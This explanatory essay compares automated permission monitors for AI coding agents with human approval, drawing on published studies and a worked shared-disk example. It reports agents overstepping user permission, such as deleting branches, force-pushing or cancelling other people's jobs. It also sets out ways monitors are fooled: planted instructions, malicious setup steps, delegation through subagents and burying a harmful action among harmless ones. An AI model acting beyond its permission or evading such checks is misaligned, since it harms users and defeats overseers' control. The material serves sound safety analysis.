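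Anthropic openly accepts that the monitor loses information when tool results are removed. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the monitor can't tell whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up. On the shared disk, the delete command is the same whether the agent copied the directory's path from the listing or guessed it from the names of similar directories. Even if the path did come from the listing, the monitor doesn't have the owner, size or date that appeared beside it.

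The current rules deal with a small part of this problem. A delete command may contain a variable, a name that the computer replaces with a real path when the command runs. If the monitor has no record of the variable's value, it blocks the command, and the agent can clear the block by writing out the full path. The path shows which directory the agent will delete, but not whose it is.

A command can also run code that isn't in the transcript. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove temporary build files and rebuild a project. The agent proposes the standard command, `make clean && make`, which follows instructions in a file called the Makefile. In one project those instructions delete only the temporary files, while in another they delete the source code and its history.

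Wu and colleagues built 102 pairs of tasks this way. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and command, but only one contains harmful code. TS-Guard, one of the monitors they tested, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the harmless ones. Its false-positive and false-negative rates therefore add up to 1, as they do for the two versions of the shared disk with identical transcripts. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless tasks, and 62.7% of the dangerous ones still ended in harm under it, compared with 71.6% with no monitor. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's monitor on an OpenAI model and hid the harm on purpose, so its rates in ordinary use could be quite different.

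### Approval for something else

Missing facts explain only some of the errors. When Anthropic examined the overeager actions that its monitor had let through, it found that in most cases the monitor had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said earlier permitted the action.

One of its examples is "clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before it joins the shared code. Suppose a user gives the agent this instruction because she wants it to delete some leftover debugging lines, and the agent also combines her twenty small commits into one. Its copy's history no longer matches the server's, so the server will accept it only through a *force-push*, which overwrites the server's version. If a colleague has added commits there in the meantime, the force-push can erase them.

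The monitor recognises the force-push as dangerous and checks whether the user authorised it. Her messages include a direct instruction about this pull request, so the monitor allows the command. But she gave only a goal and didn't mention overwriting anything. She may not know that tidying a pull request can involve it. The monitor can misread an earlier approval in the same way. If she approved a force-push to one branch an hour ago, the monitor may treat that as permission for a force-push to another.

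The branch deletion from Anthropic's log has the same structure. The user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and tried to delete them. The user hadn't said what counted as old, whether she meant the server's branches or only her local copies, or whether to include other people's branches. Deleting a local copy usually does little harm because the server still has the branch, but deleting a branch from the server affects everyone. Anthropic presents this as a case auto mode should block because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

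The monitor often allows such deletions. One of Ji and colleagues' tasks was to clean up old branches. The agent attempted 22 deletions that went beyond the user's permission, and the monitor allowed 17 of them. The agent used ordinary commands for all of these, so the monitor judged every one.

Across all four kinds of task, the monitor missed 70% of the unacceptable actions that reached it and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. If we count the file edits it never judged, the miss rate rises to 81%. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's actions came from ordinary work. Their average also depends heavily on one kind of task, deleting stored files, which accounts for 78 of the 115 misses.

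Their standard for a correct answer is also open to dispute. They count a target as permitted only if it matches the user's ticket number, belongs to her and is in the right part of the cluster, even when the request says "the stale jobs" rather than "my stale jobs". A user who wrote "the stale jobs" could have meant everybody's, in which case a monitor would have been right to let the agent cancel them all. In real work, no correct answer is set in advance, so the only way to find out what the user meant is to ask her.

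The monitor missed 94% of unacceptable actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues suggest that cancelling one job looks routine, while a command that cancels four gets more scrutiny, though part of the difference comes from the mix of tasks. When the targets were in a high-impact area, such as a production queue, the miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but the monitor also blocked 35% of acceptable actions, up from 9%. Signs of danger seem to have made the monitor stricter without making it much better at identifying what the user had permitted. In some cases it had enough information to do so, because a job with ticket number 4819 in its name isn't the job for ticket 4812. In others the answer depended on who owned the job, which the monitor may have had no way to check.

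Agents also misread permission. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an action as overeager if the user has not authorised it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads something sensitive, such as a file of passwords. Logs can usually show whether an action changed or read something. Deciding what the user authorised is harder, because most authorisation is implicit.

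Qu and colleagues then tested coding agents with no monitor running. When a request stated what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code never overstepped that limit. When the researchers deleted only that statement, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios (a figure unrelated to auto mode's 17%). So the agent could follow a written limit but was much worse at inferring one. Auto mode's monitor has to make the same inference from the same request with less information, because it hasn't read the files as the agent has.

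Anthropic says it tried rewording the monitor's instructions to fix its misreading of permission, but found no change that did more good than harm. Requiring explicit permission for every step would block much of the work users ask for, because people delegate by naming a goal and leaving the steps to the agent.

Under the current rules, the user has to give explicit permission only after the monitor has blocked an action. According to Anthropic, telling the agent "you can force-push" no longer clears a blocked force-push. The user also has to name the branch, and her approval covers only that one action unless she says it is a standing permission. If she says "don't push", the monitor blocks every push until she lifts the ban, even if the normal rules would allow it. If she says "don't deploy until I've reviewed this", the agent can't lift the ban by deciding for itself that she has finished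 reviewing.

This asymmetry makes sense if wrongly allowing a force-push does much more harm than asking the user another question. But it gives some work back to the user. To approve a blocked deletion on the shared disk, the engineer has to name the directory. To do that responsibly, she has to check what is in it and judge whether it can be deleted, which is the work she had hoped to hand over.

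Users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex can open a list of recently refused actions, pick one, and approve that exact action for a single retry, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains. The monitor still checks the retry, but it doesn't have to interpret the user's words to work out which action they approved. Claude Code has a similar list of recently blocked actions. This approach works well for actions the monitor has stopped, but it doesn't help with those it wrongly allowed.

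### When one agent instructs another

An *orchestrator* is an agent that starts and instructs a second agent, called a *subagent*, which works in a separate session. Suppose the engineer asks for more space on the shared disk and adds that the visiting group's folders are off limits. The orchestrator lists the directories, chooses the large one and instructs a subagent to delete `/shared/runs_2023` and report how much space that frees.

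In the subagent's session, this instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. It names both the action and the exact path, so it is more explicit than anything the engineer wrote, and it would satisfy even the strict rule for approving a blocked action. The orchestrator chose the directory, but to a monitor that reads only this session, the choice looks like the user's.

*Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for AI agents, found incidentally that the position of an instruction can strongly affect auto mode's verdicts. To get verdicts on particular tool calls, the researchers had the agent propose them by adding an instruction to the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. That is partly how it should work, since users are entitled to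 authorise actions, but it becomes a problem when another agent wrote the message.

Auto mode therefore checks a task when the orchestrator delegates it, while the engineer's own words are still in the transcript. The monitor can compare her request for space with the order to delete `/shared/runs_2023` and recognise that an agent picked the directory. It then judges each of the subagent's actions as usual. When the subagent finishes, the monitor reviews all of its actions before passing its report to the orchestrator. If the monitor finds a problem, it still delivers the report with a warning added, but the directory has already been deleted.

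The check at delegation works best when the orchestrator's instruction is specific. If the orchestrator only asks the subagent to tidy the largest directories, the instruction is close to what the engineer asked for, and the monitor may reasonably allow it. The subagent then decides what to delete, and the monitor checks that decision against the orchestrator's instruction, which doesn't mention the visiting group. Both checks could be reasonable given the information available, and the engineer's limit would still be lost. Anthropic's published error rates don't separate subagents from other cases, so it is unclear how often this happens.

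A limit can disappear within a single session too. When a session gets too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces older messages with a summary. The monitor doesn't store the engineer's limits separately, so it has to find them in the transcript each time it makes a decision. If the summary leaves out her message about the visiting group, the monitor stops enforcing that limit. Anthropic recommends writing a fixed rule for any limit that must hold.

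### Monitors that read more

OpenAI's two monitors for its coding agent both receive more of the transcript than Anthropic's design does. The internal review receives more than Auto-review, a gate that also runs in the public version of Codex.

| | Auto mode | Codex Auto-review | OpenAI's internal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's messages to the user | No | Yes | Yes |
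| The agent's chain of thought | No | No | Yes |
| Tool results | No | The relevant ones | Yes |
| When it judges | Before the action | Before the action | After the turn |
| The owner's name in the disk listing | Missing | Present if the shortened transcript keeps it | Present |

Auto-review works from a shortened transcript. It can also run read-only lookups, though OpenAI says these are rare. It can therefore often tell where a path or a job name came from. But it also has to read the agent's own account of its work and any text the agent fetched from outside, both of which Anthropic removed from its own monitor's input to protect the monitor.

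Auto-review also judges far fewer actions. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. The monitor reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The monitor approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

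This arrangement works well when the sandbox contains nothing that belongs to anyone else. But if the engineer gives Codex the shared disk as its working folder, the agent can delete the colleague's directory without leaving the sandbox, and the monitor won't review the deletion. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tasks would never have reached its monitor.

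In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions. That figure isn't comparable with auto mode's 17% miss rate, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic, and Anthropic's monitor also did better on its synthetic set than on real actions. Anthropic's sample was also small, so its result is consistent with a miss rate anywhere from 9 to 30%, which includes 9.7%. Neither company has published a test of both monitors on the same actions.

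The internal review has the most information. In the shared disk case, it would have the listing and could also read the agent's reason for choosing the directory. If the agent had concluded that the files were abandoned because nobody had touched them for months, a monitor could recognise that inference as weak, even though the agent was sincere. Auto mode's monitor receives only the resulting command.

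Reading the chain of thought matters most when an agent's intentions are bad. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could send Auto-review a harmless-looking request, and they recommend monitoring the chain of thought as well. Anthropic also considers monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions complementary. Reading the reasoning can expose an agent whose actions look harmless, but an agent that keeps its intentions out of its reasoning and then does something forbidden can be caught by a monitor that judges only actions.

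The extra material takes time and computing power to process, and a review at the end of the turn comes too late to save the directory. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may also start to judge the work from the agent's point of view, as can happen to AI systems that analyse transcripts after an incident.

Wu and colleagues tested how seeing more of the conversation affects a monitor by giving the same model either the command alone or the full dialogue, including shortened tool results. With the dialogue, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%. But the share of harmless tasks in which the monitor blocked the command rose from 52.0% to 61.8%, so at least part of the improvement came from blocking more commands overall.

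They then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the monitor a short report of what the command had done. When the monitor saw only the command and the report, just one of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the monitor blocked none of the harmless ones. When they added the full dialogue, eight dangerous tasks ended in harm. The numbers are small and each task ran only once, but the results fit Anthropic's finding that giving a monitor more of the transcript can make it worse. The tasks were unusual in that no user would have wanted the hidden damage. On the shared disk, a report might show that the command deletes two terabytes of old results, but the monitor would still need the engineer's messages to determine whether she had asked for that.

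## When a monitor with less context does better than a person with more

A perfectly rational decision-maker never does worse with more information, because she can ignore whatever doesn't help. But Wu and colleagues' monitor let more dangerous commands through when it was also given the full dialogue. People fall short of the rational standard too. The engineer with the shared disk knows far more than her monitor does, but her knowledge protects the colleague's results only when she stops to think about the command in front of her.

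### The cost of missing context

Putting a figure on missing context requires a value for each outcome. Let *u*(*d*, *s*) be the value of decision *d* (allow or block) when the true state of the disk is *s*. An ideal decider with information *I* always picks the decision with the highest expected value given *I*. Her average result is

*V*(*I*) = E[ max over *d* of E[ *u*(*d*, *s*) | *I* ] ]

where E stands for an average. The loss from missing context is then

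loss = *V*(transcript and full context) − *V*(transcript and what the overseer passed on)

For an ideal decider, this loss can't be negative, because with the full context she could write the overseer's notes herself, ignore everything else, and decide exactly as someone with only the notes would. She would decide differently only where she expected to do better.

The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result in the early 1950s. One source of information is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it from the other by leaving things out or adding random errors, without observing anything new. Blackwell showed that a garbling is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision. He also proved the converse, that if one source is worth at least as much as another for every possible decision, the second must be a garbling of the first.

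An overseer's notes are normally an incomplete or distorted version of what she knows. But a live query of the disk may turn up something she never knew, so a monitor that can run one might do better than even an ideal overseer.

In the shared disk example, suppose that 90% of directories that look like this one hold scratch (temporary files nobody needs) and 10% hold the only copy of some data. Deleting scratch is worth +1, deleting an only copy is worth −50, and blocking the deletion is worth 0. These numbers are invented, like the thousand-to-one ratio used earlier for the same disk.

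With full context, an ideal decider allows deleting scratch and blocks the rest, which yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 per request. A monitor with only the transcript can't tell the two apart. Allowing everything would yield 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1, so it blocks everything and gets 0, a loss of 0.9 per request from missing context.

The engineer has the full context, but suppose she looks at a request with probability *a* and otherwise clicks "approve". She averages 0.9 when she looks and −4.1 when she doesn't, or 0.9*a* − 4.1(1 − *a*) = 5*a* − 4.1 overall. A monitor that knows nothing about the directory, and so blocks every deletion, scores zero, which is better than her average if she looks at fewer than 82% of requests.

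| Who decides | Average value per request |
|---|---|
| Engineer who always looks | 0.9 |
| Monitor with notes that settle 80% of cases | 0.72 |
| Monitor with the transcript only | 0 |
| Engineer who looks at half the requests | −1.6 |
| Engineer who never looks | −4.1 |

The second row assumes that the monitor can correctly decide 80% of cases of each kind from the notes and that it blocks the other 20%, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. To beat that monitor, the engineer would have to look at more than 96% of requests.

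Notes can also be wrong. If they label a share *e* of the only copies they cover as scratch, then allowing whatever they call scratch is worth 0.9 − 5*e* per covered case, which reaches zero at *e* = 0.18. Beyond 18%, an ideal monitor would block those directories as well, and the notes would be worth nothing. A monitor that kept trusting them would do worse than one with no notes. At 30% it would average −0.48. (Notes that were right when someone wrote them can drift into this range as the disk changes.)

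The monitor's advantage depends on how many directories hold an only copy. If one in a thousand did, allowing everything would yield 0.949, against 0.999 with full context. An ideal monitor without context would then approve everything, just as a distracted engineer does, and she would do better than the monitor if she were even slightly attentive. With these values, blocking everything becomes the better default once more than about 2% of directories hold an only copy. Because a distracted person approves by default, an ideal monitor without context does better only where blocking is the better default. Real monitors also make mistakes, even when they have the relevant facts.

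### How often people look

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people approve prompts reflexively, a habit usually called *approval fatigue*.

An approval rate by itself is weak evidence of fatigue. On the disk above, an engineer who checked every deletion would approve 90% of them and one who checked none would approve them all, so an engineer who approved 97% would have checked 30%. But if only 3% of directories held an only copy, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. OpenAI's Auto-review approves 99.1% of the requests it receives in Trębacz and colleagues' sample, but that doesn't imply that it fails to read them.

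Many people avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed one agent to start another with every check disabled.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

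In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains. The engineer could read such a prompt carefully and learn nothing about her colleague's directory. So *a* in the formula above has to be the chance that she both looks and understands what the command will do, which is lower than the chance that she looks.

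People do seem to read some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Part of that gap must come from people who wanted a different approach, since a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic has tested attention more directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study, run in an environment built for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

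Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the other counts can be found by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught hardly anything that auto mode missed. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, they refused six, or about 5%. If both had reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

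Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random, and people who get through 50 prompts in a session may have been clicking quickly from the start. Even the early rate is so low that most of the problem exists before any decline. If the engineer looked at 17% of requests, she would average −3.25 on the disk above.

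This is good evidence about attention but much weaker evidence about context, because the testers had no context that auto mode lacked. The code wasn't theirs, they had no colleagues whose files were at risk, and anyone who read the command could have recognised the danger. In the shared disk case, the delete command looks ordinary, and only the engineer could know it was dangerous. A monitor that blocks 89% of obviously dangerous commands may block far fewer commands like this one, as auto mode did when Ji and colleagues tested it on requests with unclear permission.

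It is hard to guess whether users working in their own codebases would do better than the testers. Having something to lose should help, but they have also approved thousands of similar commands without trouble and may have become less careful.

The study also measures only one kind of error, so a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode doesn't do that, since it blocked only 0.4% of acceptable actions in Anthropic's earlier test, but that test involved different people, different commands and an earlier version. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, auto mode's 1,053 verdicts are mostly repeats of the same tests, and the 89% is less certain than the sample size suggests.

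### Comparisons from real work

Anthropic's second comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, with harm at the level of, for example, deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level.

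The people approving actions here had their own projects and their own context, so the result applies more directly to the engineer. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the pipeline flags each kind. Suppose it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Then 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions in every 10,000 would contain serious harm, and auto mode would be slightly worse. The pipeline could flag auto mode sessions more often if, for example, it still flags a session when auto mode blocks the action.

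Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a production database, where production-level harm is possible, may well prefer to approve commands by hand. The grading model had to judge whether the user had asked for the action, which language models often get wrong, as auto mode's misreadings of "clean up the PR" show. Such errors would affect both groups, so they matter less to the gap than the flagging does.

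OpenAI's results for Auto-review mainly concern interruptions and don't compare its safety with that of human reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than those with manual approval. They measured its 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had approved, so the rate shows that Auto-review rarely obstructs people, but not that those people were right to approve the requests. They cite users' fatigue and lack of expertise as reasons for building Auto-review.

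OpenAI tested safety mostly on synthetic cases. Auto-review stopped 99.3% of actions that followed an attacker's planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload files. The figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI says the monitor let those cases through mostly because it judged them not serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. Destructive deletion is the category that matters on the shared disk, and how serious a deletion is depends on what was in the directory. Auto-review scored 96.1% on a separate test of long transcripts, but that test counts a success if the monitor would have rejected any action in the transcript, which is easier than rejecting the right one.

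OpenAI makes a stronger claim for the internal monitor that reads everything after the fact. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says that over five months and tens of millions of coding sessions, this monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported, plus others they hadn't. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many from OpenAI's deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and no real conversation reached the highest alert level.

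This is the only comparison in which the people had full context and the monitor had to match them. If employees mostly reported agents that visibly dodged a restriction, the monitor could recognise those cases from the transcript alone. Matching the employees would be remarkable if they also reported discovering a week later that an agent had deleted the wrong results. The coverage doesn't say how many reports there were. Employees also report only what they notice, so a mistake that both they and the monitor missed wouldn't count against the claim.

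### An outside study, and a model of fatigue

Anthropic and OpenAI ran or commissioned all of these comparisons, and both sell the product that performed better. No outside team appears to have repeated the tester study. Ji and colleagues had no human reviewers to compare with auto mode.

The closest independent work is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people without a software background each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, mostly email and an airport trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

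One group approved or refused every action, and blocked 59.6% of the seven bad ones. For a second group, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5, though not Anthropic's auto mode) let some actions through and sent the rest to the person. It sent all seven bad actions, along with three of the 11 that the task required. This group blocked 53.9% of the bad actions. With groups of 34 and 44, the difference could easily be chance, but every failure in the second group came from a person approving an action that the model had correctly sent them. If the model had blocked those actions instead of sending them to the person, it would have stopped all seven bad ones, along with three that the user needed.

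Some of those approvals were deliberate. People in the second group approved the assistant's unrequested call to the airport 84% of the time, probably because they were happy for it to call. Without that action, the approval rate falls to about 40%. Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they had only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. They also had nothing real at stake.

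Yan's second group was no more careful than the first, even though it had 10 prompts instead of 18. This is slight evidence against the hope that people look harder when they get fewer prompts, though ten minutes with 18 prompts may not be enough to tire anyone.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewers who tire. A simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. Turan ran the simulation on 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, with an automated guard that could allow an action or send it to the reviewer.

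| Reviewer's capacity | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything | At the best setting | Share sent to the reviewer at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

Letting the guard decide some actions alone was safer in every case, even though it made mistakes, because each routine request used up attention that the reviewer would need for a dangerous one later. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 50 harmless actions were enough for the malicious one to succeed 40% of the time. With a guard that sent 26%, the attacker needed more than 100 harmless actions before the malicious one ever succeeded.

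Turan says these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to data from real people. Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% is in the same direction as the curve, but its testers missed most of the danger even before they tired, so a realistic curve would start much lower.

The same trade-off applies to the monitor with notes. It blocked the 20% of deletions that it couldn't decide from the notes, but it could ask the engineer about them instead. That would add 0.2 × (5*a* − 4.1) to its average of 0.72, so asking helps only if she looks at more than 82% of those questions. If she looked at all of them, the average would rise to 0.9, the full-context value. She would have a fifth as many requests to read as before, but nobody has measured on real work whether that is enough to change her habits.

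### Fixed limits or a model's judgment

Some critics would rather not rely on either the tired person or the monitor. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), the software developer Simon Willison argued for *deterministic* limits, which are ordinary software rules that always give the same answer to the same request. For example, a sandbox without network access can't leak a file, however persuasive the reason for sending it. A language model's verdict on the same request can vary, so an attacker can keep trying until the model allows it.

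His example was auto mode's standard permission to install packages that a project already lists. This would let through an attack hidden in a new version of a listed package, even though the permission sounds harmless. Such an attack on a package called LiteLLM had come to light the same morning.

In August, after Anthropic published its tests, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve commands. But he pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted independent confirmation. He also described an attack he thought no version of auto mode could stop. A package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files with a second package, which steals data, before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary setup work, and the monitor lacks context about who wrote the second package and why.

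Anthropic answers such worries with a test it commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm tried 72 scenarios ten times each, with instructions planted in content that the agent would read. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. That is a good result for the product but little evidence about the monitor, because the firm found that attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no permission checks, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. The firm had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model.

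The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about monitors. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review (OpenAI has since released a new version). The gate and the sandbox that comes with it therefore prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded with full access. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands in their own red-teaming. They write that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and they don't expect systems of this class to provide deterministic guarantees.

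Expressivity matters because much of what people want from an agent doesn't fit a fixed rule. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules developers had written in plain English for Claude Code with the software's built-in controls. Its automated classifier labelled 16.6% of the rules as covered by those controls, and checks by human annotators suggested that even this was too high. "Never commit secrets", for example, is about what a file contains, while permission rules match commands, file paths and web domains.

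Users may also decline to set firm limits when they can. In Yan's third group, 35 people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked less overreach than either of the other groups. For private data, "never" would have stopped every unwanted action in the study without blocking any necessary ones, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known that in advance, which is a fair reason not to commit to "never".

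On the shared disk, a fixed ban on deletion gives the same result as the monitor with no context. Nothing bad happens, and the disk stays full. A fixed list of protected directories does better, but someone has to know which directories to include.

The most useful fixed safeguard there would probably be one that makes mistakes easy to undo. Suppose the disk keeps deleted files for a month, so that deleting an only copy means a loss of 1 instead of 50. Allowing every deletion is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even if the monitor doesn't know whose directory is whose, and the loss from missing context shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1. If the colleague is on leave for six weeks, though, the month runs out and the loss from deleting an only copy is 50 again. Leaked secrets have no comparable safeguard, because nobody can take them back. Willison's case for cutting off access is therefore strongest for secrets,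 and much weaker for a disk that the agent has to clean.

Anthropic recommends combining the two approaches. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the announcement that Willison was responding to in March, advises running auto mode in isolated environments and warns that the monitor may not know enough about the user's environment to recognise a risk. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", categories such as sending secrets to an outside address that the monitor is designed never to approve. A model still has to recognise that an action belongs to one of these categories, so hard denies aren't deterministic. The software checks a user's own permission rules before the monitor runs, so those rules don't depend on the model's judgement.

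### Reviewing high-stakes changes by hand

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice is odd because it appears in the same announcement as the 13.6% figure.

Higher stakes alone don't favour a human reviewer. If losing the only copy were scored at −500 instead of −50, the engineer would have to look at more than 98% of requests, up from 82%, to do better than a monitor that blocks everything. A person who clicks through prompts is most dangerous when the stakes are high, which is when Anthropic recommends human review.

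The advice makes sense only for reviewers who are paying close attention. In March, Anthropic said that auto mode was no replacement for *careful* human review on such systems, but the August study compared it with people who had no particular reason to be careful. An engineer who knows that the next command will change a production database may well stop, open the directory and message her colleague. Users reject 39% of plans, which is a small sign that people engage with a request when it looks important. But no published study has measured how often engineers catch a bad command on a system they know and care about.

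Switching to manual approval also means giving up the monitor. For the changes that matter most, it would be safer to use both and let either one stop the command. With Anthropic's testers, that would have added only six catches to auto mode's 937, because the commands were obviously dangerous and the testers had no knowledge of their own to add. The engineer would help with commands that look ordinary, such as deleting a large directory that nobody has touched for months.

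## Writing the context down

The engineer can't study every deletion, but she can write down once what would make her stop one. The software can then pass what she wrote to the monitor for every action it judges, at any hour.

### Where the text goes

Auto mode's written policy is a fixed template with editable text in the middle. That text covers which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to make. It starts with more than twenty block rules that Anthropic wrote, against actions like deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logs and tampering with jobs the agent didn't start.

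Users write the entries in ordinary prose, and Anthropic's configuration guide advises them to describe their systems as they would to a new engineer. By default the monitor trusts only the agent's working folder and the servers linked to its repository, so it treats a company's own storage as external until someone lists it. Hard denies apply whatever the user asks for, but *soft denies* can be overridden by a written exception or by the kind of explicit permission that clears a blocked force-push.

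The monitor also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code loads for its agent, so a line such as "never force-push" reaches both. But the monitor ignores any trust or block entries in the repository's own settings files, because otherwise whoever supplied the code could also set the permissions.

Companies that use Codex can replace one section of Auto-review's policy with their own text. Individual users can write a policy too, but the company's takes precedence, according to OpenAI. Claude Code combines the company's and the developer's policies, so a developer's personal exception can override a company's soft deny. A company that wants a firm limit needs a hard deny or a fixed permission rule.

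Users who edit the policy can remove its default protections by accident. A Claude Code user who writes one soft deny but leaves out the placeholder for the default list loses every built-in soft deny, including those against force-pushes and production deployments. OpenAI tells users to copy its entire default policy before they change anything.

In practice, people may write very little. An engineering manager at Garner Health, one of the customers Anthropic interviewed, made only one change, to stop auto mode from approving messages to other people.

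### A policy for the shared disk

Using auto mode's categories, the engineer might write this.

| Category | Her text |
|---|---|
| Environment | `/shared` is a disk that our team shares with a visiting group, whose folders are in `/shared/visitors`. Nobody backs it up. |
| Hard deny | Deleting, moving or changing anything in `/shared/visitors` |
| Soft deny | Deleting any other directory on `/shared` |
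| Allow | Deleting files in `/shared/tmp` that nobody has changed for 30 days |

These four entries settle some decisions and leave others open.

| What the agent proposes | Result under the policy |
|---|---|
| Delete `/shared/visitors/logs` | Block, even if the engineer asks for it |
| Delete `/shared/runs_2023` after she asks for more space | Block until she names the directory |
| Delete files in `/shared/tmp` older than 30 days | Allow |
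| Compress `/shared/runs_2023` and remove the originals | Unclear: the directory goes, but the data survive |
| Empty a results file in `/shared/runs_2023` | Unclear: the directory survives, but the data go |

The policy prevents the original accident, in which a request for space led straight to a deletion. But it does this by returning the decision to the engineer, so the monitor will allow the deletion if she has forgotten about her colleague's results and types "delete runs_2023".

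Even the settled cases can go wrong. A colleague may have stored some results in `/shared/tmp` before going on leave. The monitor doesn't receive directory listings, so it can't confirm that a file is 30 days old and has to rely on the delete command to select files by age. When the visitors move out, the engineer can't clear their folders through the agent until someone edits the policy.

Claude Code includes a command that has a model review custom rules for ambiguity. That review might well catch the problem with compression, but it can't reveal whose results are in `runs_2023`.

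### Why the policy runs out

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every possible situation. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, assumed that some situations are too expensive to list in advance and asked who decides when one of them comes up. They called the power to decide *residual rights of control*, and argued that it belongs to whoever owns the asset.

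The engineer faces the same trade-off. Suppose she knows 2,000 facts about the disk and could write each one down in a minute. Writing them all down would take 33 hours, most of it spent on facts that will never affect a deletion. It is reasonable for her to stop early, even though a colleague may later lose months of work because of a fact she left out.

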